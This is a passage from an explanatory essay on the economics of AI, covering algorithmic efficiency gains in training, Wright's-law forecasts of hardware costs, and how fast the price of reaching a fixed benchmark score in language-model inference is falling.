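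The estimate ranges from no improvement to a factor of 50, and most of the uncertainty comes from k. The first two generations of Llama imply that the computation needed falls four- or fivefold a year, and the third implies twentyfold. Using a single figure of sixfold a year also assumes that a new method helps small and large training runs equally. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses methods that help little in a small run and a lot in a large one. For these methods, an annual rate is meaningful only for a specified size of run.

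Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on which models are used as the starting point. A December 2025 forum post, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, argued for a far higher rate. A commenter objected that the result depended on models such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous amounts of computation to make up for inefficient methods. Later models could match them with much less computation, partly because the originals were inefficient. An estimate of how soon others can reproduce a particular model should include that part of the saving, but a measure of progress in the best methods should not.

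According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that much of the recent gain in capabilities came from better algorithms, not only more computation. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outside estimates had typically been too high. (At peak speed, about 3,300 H100s would take a year to perform 10^26 operations.) Outside researchers usually have to rely on such estimates to study algorithmic efficiency. If the estimates have become more inflated over time, training compute has grown more slowly than the published trend, and algorithms have improved faster.

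The table compares the main rates. Its last row divides the training compute needed for a fixed capability (one-sixth) by the gain in computing speed per dollar (1.49).

| Quantity | Change per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier models | 5 times as much |
| Cost of training frontier models | 3.5 times as much |
| Computing speed per dollar | 1.49 times as much |
| Training compute for a fixed capability | about one-sixth (range: unchanged to one-fiftieth) |
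| Hardware cost of training to a fixed capability | about one-ninth |

A fall to one-ninth is a drop of 89% a year, but the range in Ho and colleagues would put it anywhere from 33% to nearly 99%. The figure leaves out the cost of discovering the better methods, including researchers' salaries and the computation used in failed experiments. Wright's law has no obvious x for this part of the fall. Developers do not train the same model repeatedly, and a count of all the models ever trained would mix student projects with billion-dollar systems.

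### The rules that forecasters use

ARK Invest, an investment firm whose funds buy technology shares, applies Wright's law to AI hardware. It has forecast that the cost of producing a unit of AI computing will fall by 53% a year, and that better algorithms will cut training costs by a further 47% a year. Together, these declines would reduce the cost of training each year to about a quarter of the previous year's (0.47 × 0.53 ≈ 0.25), which gives ARK's headline figure of a 75% annual fall.

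ARK's forecast that hardware costs will fall 53% a year is much more optimistic than the 33% a year that Epoch AI's figures imply. After five years, costs would be about 2% of their original level at ARK's rate and about 14% at Epoch AI's. Part of the gap could arise because ARK measures production cost, while Epoch AI mostly measures purchase price. If Nvidia's margins grew over the period, costs fell faster than prices. But with the exponent of 0.44 from the worked example, ARK's forecast would require cumulative output to grow more than fivefold every year, which is hard to sustain for long. ARK's forecast for algorithms looks cautious, because Ho and colleagues' central estimate is equivalent to a fall of 83% a year. ARK may therefore underestimate the total fall in cost even if its use of Wright's law overestimates the fall in hardware costs.

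Forecasters of AI capabilities have mostly used rules other than Wright's law. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive, which shaped much of the later work, treated hardware progress as a function of time. Cotra assumed that computing per dollar would double about every two and a half years, or grow 32% a year, and eventually level off, regardless of how many chips the world bought.

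Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses research spending instead. If H is the amount of computation a dollar of hardware provides and I is spending on hardware research, then

growth rate of H = θ·H^(−φ)·I^λ

The constant θ sets the overall pace, and λ is the return to extra spending. When φ is positive, each improvement is harder to find than the last. Growth also slows as hardware approaches the model's ceiling on efficiency. If the ceiling were 1,000 times today's efficiency, growth would be half its underlying rate once hardware was about 32 times better, halfway to the ceiling on a logarithmic scale.

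Far below the ceiling, this rule can look exactly like Wright's law. Suppose research spending grows steadily at rate i. For H to grow steadily too, the rising difficulty must cancel the rising spending, so H grows at rate λi/φ. If research spending also keeps pace with cumulative output, as it might when chip makers reinvest a fixed share of their sales, then i = g and

w = m/g = λ/φ

The data would fall on a perfect experience curve even though nobody had learned anything from production. The two rules would make different predictions only if research budgets and output stopped growing together, for example if governments ordered huge numbers of existing chips without funding new designs. GATE would then predict no extra improvement in the technology. It would even predict higher costs at first, because it assumes that rapid expansion runs into bottlenecks in factories and specialised equipment,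 and that the cost of adding capacity rises more than proportionally with the speed of expansion.

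## The falling price of running language models

A developer trains a model once but pays for chips and electricity every time the model answers a request, a step known as inference. Developers usually charge customers by the token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The price per token is a poor guide to progress because models differ in how many tokens they need for the same job, and reasoning models write out long working before they answer. If a model charges $10 per million tokens and uses 1,000 tokens on a question, the answer costs one cent. If another model charges $2 per million tokens but uses 20,000 tokens on the same question, the answer costs four cents.

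Researchers therefore track the price of fixed performance, the lowest price at which any available model reaches a given benchmark score. Many models score higher when they use more tokens per question, so each of these has a curve of cost against score. Plotting the curves of all models available on a given date together shows the lowest price for each score, and repeating this for later dates shows how fast that price falls.

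### What a given score costs

Epoch AI's *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) applied this method to five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023, the price of reaching a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year.

The best-known example uses GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that in January 2025 a model from OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% for $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop. At the usual rate of 13-fold a year, the price would have fallen only about 47-fold in 18 months.

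Part of the difference is that the price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score. It falls at a rate of about 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. But if the rate slows steadily over those two years, the price of a typical score would fall only about 140-fold in the first 18 months.

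The rate of decline also varies by subject, from 7- to 10-fold a year on game puzzles to 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), costs on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, changed little for about a year and then dropped sharply in mid-2026. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score.

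### From benchmark scores to finished work

The price of the cheapest model that reaches a given score can fall much faster than prices across the whole market. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) estimated monthly changes in the price per token, holding the model's capability fixed. From January 2025 to July 2026 the price fell by about 40% a year (95% interval: 10% to 59%), a factor of 1.7, compared with Roodman's 13. It did not fall in the last seven months of that period.

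Zhu's figure covers the whole price list, which explains only part of the gap. Among models above a fixed level of capability, the lowest price per token fell by 37% or 57% a year, depending on the level. Some of the rest probably comes from newer models needing fewer tokens per question, and some from differences in the dates and scores used in the two studies.

A small new model may also match an older model's score without matching its ability, if test questions leaked into its training data. Six of the nine benchmarks that Zhu could check showed patterns consistent with such leaks. Without those six, the estimated fall in the price per token shrinks from 40% to 29% a year.

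One reader of Roodman and Bye's summary commented that real projects, unlike benchmark questions, involve retries, checking and a person who approves the result, and that the cost of all this should fall much more slowly. If a task costs $10, of which $1 goes to the model and $9 to a person who checks its output, a 13-fold fall in the price of the model reduces the total by about 9%. Zhu could not establish any fall in the quality-adjusted price per completed task, where a task was an item in a fixed set of tests. But the data covered only 14 of the 87 models that had set the lowest prices in Epoch AI's study, so this result does not contradict Roodman's.

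In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a benchmark grew 3- to 18-fold a year. This can happen even while the price of a fixed level of performance falls. If inference becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much of it, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the improvement among the most cost-effective models was associated with higher spending per question.

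Epoch AI has argued that the high cost of a record benchmark score may not last. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran o3 at its highest setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. If that price fell 13-fold a year, the same performance would cost about $230 per task after one year and $18 after two.

### Hardware, algorithms and competition

Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate the causes of the fall in price. They calculated the price of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying its lowest advertised token prices, from April 2024 to November 2025, by the number of tokens it used. They kept only models that beat every earlier one on either price or score. They estimated that the price of a given score fell about 5-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 12-fold on a set of competition mathematics problems.

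To remove the effect of competition, the researchers repeated the estimate for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies sell access to the same open-weight model, so none can charge much more than it costs to run. They then divided the yearly price decline by the improvement in hardware, assuming that a given amount of computing gets 30% cheaper each year. They attributed the remaining decline, about threefold a year, to better algorithms. Prices fell faster among all models than among open-weight ones, and the difference is a rough measure of how much profit margins shrank.

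| Cause | GPQA Diamond | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4-fold a year | 1.4-fold a year |
| Better algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Total (the three multiplied) | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

The hardware figure is close to Epoch AI's more recent estimate for AI chips, so using that estimate instead would barely change the result. The choice of models matters far more. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than cheaper hardware alone would explain. Excluding models that offered no improvement makes sense for a buyer seeking the best deal, but it biases the estimate towards falling prices. On a third benchmark, which uses real software problems, the data were too limited to rule out zero progress.

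"Algorithms" here covers everything technical except hardware. One example is the mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of a model works on each token. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, built a model with 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that uses only 37 billion of them per token. Another example is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. The small model is much cheaper to run, but someone must first pay for the large one. Developers can get a similar saving by training a small model for longer than usual. Both methods move part of the cost from running models to training them, and Gundlach and colleagues did not estimate how much of the threefold gain comes from this shift.

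*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimated whether AI research could speed itself up, using a rate of algorithmic progress. The paper gave the GPQA Diamond figure of 3.2-fold a 90% range of 1.5 to 6.8, then combined it with three estimates from other kinds of evidence, mostly on the computation needed for training, to reach about 2.5-fold a year. The lowest of the four estimates was about 1.1-fold, because it left out methods whose benefit grows with the size of the training run.

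The effect of competition on prices is harder to measure. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) dates a change in pricing to May 2024, when DeepSeek began selling a model at $0.14 per million input tokens and OpenAI released GPT-4o, which offered GPT-4's level of performance for $5 instead of $30. Du attributes almost none of the fall in prices to hardware. But the study relies on about 60 hand-collected prices, and its "productivity" category covers whatever the other factors don't explain, so it may include lower profit margins.

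Prices may even be below cost. Another of Roodman and Bye's readers, Nils Lehr, objected that investors have covered large losses at AI companies, so some of the fall in prices may be a subsidy. Only a growing subsidy would affect the trend, because a constant one lowers the first and last prices by the same proportion. Suppose that over two years companies went from charging 1.5 times their costs to charging half their costs. Prices would fall threefold with no technical progress. But a 13-fold annual fall is 169-fold over two years, so costs would still have fallen about 56-fold, or 7.5-fold a year. A subsidy is also less likely to explain the fall for open-weight models, since many of the companies that sell access to them did not develop them and have less reason to sell at a loss.

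### A learning rate for tokens

If the price of fixed performance and the number of tokens sold both change at steady rates, Sahal's formula, w = m/g, turns them into an experience curve. For a 13-fold annual fall in price and tenfold growth in tokens,

w = ln 13/ln 10 ≈ 1.11

This gives a learning rate of about 54%. The table shows how much the result depends on the two inputs.

| Growth in tokens per year | Learning rate if price falls 13-fold a year | Learning rate if price falls 5.3-fold a year |
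|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 72% | 57% |
| 10-fold | 54% | 39% |

Most of these rates are far higher than those in manufacturing, which are about 20% for airframes and individual generations of memory chips, 23% for solar panels and 44% for transistors.

The growth rates in the table are assumptions, because no public series counts the tokens processed across the whole market. For 2025, Zhu could match usage data to only 56 models on one marketplace. Spending on computing is a rough substitute. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its recent findings, this spending has been growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Because hardware also gets cheaper, a company that spends four times as much can buy about six times as much computing as the year before. Using that sixfold growth as the measure of output gives a learning rate of about 63%, although the spending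 covers training as well as inference.

A deeper problem is that any learning rate above 50% implies shrinking total spending on the product, because w is greater than 1 and the price falls faster than the quantity grows. If the price fell 13-fold and the number of tokens grew tenfold every year, buyers would spend 23% less each year. That could well be true of the level of performance that was impressive in 2024, but it is hard to believe of AI as a whole. The calculation compares the price of one level of performance with the sales of every level, including better models that did not exist when the price series began.

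One way to make the two match is to measure output as the amount of fixed performance that total spending could buy. If spending grows fourfold a year while the price falls 13-fold, that amount grows 52-fold. The learning rate is then about 36%, much closer to that of a manufactured product. But this measure has the same flaw as counting chips by their computing power, because the falling price enters both sides of the calculation.

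Nobody appears to have fitted a proper experience curve to AI inference. That would require records of how many tokens people used at each level of performance and what it cost to produce them. AI companies have this information about their own models, but they have little reason to publish it.

### Does heavy use make models cheaper?

Heavy use can lower costs. A chip has to read a model's parameters from memory to produce each token, and one reading can serve many customers' requests at once. As Du notes, the cost per token therefore falls as providers process larger batches and keep their chips busier. This is an economy of scale, however, and depends on current traffic. If half the customers left, cumulative output would keep rising but the cost per token would go up, much as labour hours per bomber rose at Boeing's plant in 1944.

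Large sales also justify spending more to make a model efficient. Tadepalli cites an estimate that a tenfold cut in the computation needed to run a model takes 10 to 100 times as much computation in training. Suppose one version of a model costs $1 million to train, and a second version, ten times cheaper to run, costs $100 million to train. A developer who expects to spend $10 million running the first version should choose it. One who expects to spend $1 billion running it would save about $800 million overall by choosing the second. This choice depends on expected demand, but past use also helps by providing the money and showing which kinds of request are worth making cheaper.

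The slowing of the price decline also fits Wright's law if experience is counted separately for each level of performance. Cumulative use then starts at zero, so the first doublings come quickly. If annual use of a given level grows tenfold a year from its launch and the learning rate is 37%, Wright's law predicts that ten weeks after launch the price will be falling at a rate of 75-fold a year, and two years after launch at 4.7-fold a year. These rates match Roodman and Bye's figures. The match is only weak support for Wright's law, because two numbers are easy to fit when the learning rate and starting date can be chosen freely, and Roodman and Bye's own explanation, an early premium, fits equally well.

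The prices of individual models are harder to reconcile with learning from use. Companies serve a popular model for months, so if practice made it much cheaper to run, its price should gradually fall. Zhu found that the prices of models already on sale fell only about 7% a year. Half of the total fall in quality-adjusted prices came in two months, February and September 2025, when new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. Companies may have kept the savings on older models as profit, as Nvidia could have done with its H100, but the savings that reached customers came mostly from new designs.

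DeepSeek's success also suggests that a company does not need much experience of its own. According to Du's figures, it introduced R1 at $0.55 per million input tokens, when OpenAI was charging $15 for its o1 reasoning model, and DeepSeek's market share rose from zero to 13% within 18 months. It may have accepted thin margins or losses to win customers. Even so, Henderson's advice to seize market share early would have been a poor guide to this market.

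Research, rather than cumulative output, could explain the falling price. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. This is equivalent to a learning rate of 52%, with research in place of output, and the 95% range is 27% to 83%. The estimate is a ratio of the growth rates of efficiency and of staff numbers at AI companies, so it cannot show that research caused the gains.

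Low prices increase use, which would produce a downward-sloping curve even if developers learned nothing from it. Fortune (2026) describes an industry that invests roughly 2% of GDP a year on the premise that businesses will either pay more for smarter models or use far more of them.

If running models had the same 20% learning rate as airframes and memory chips, tenfold annual growth in tokens would cut costs about 2.1-fold a year. Hardware, research and competition would then have to account for the remaining sixfold of Roodman's 13-fold fall.
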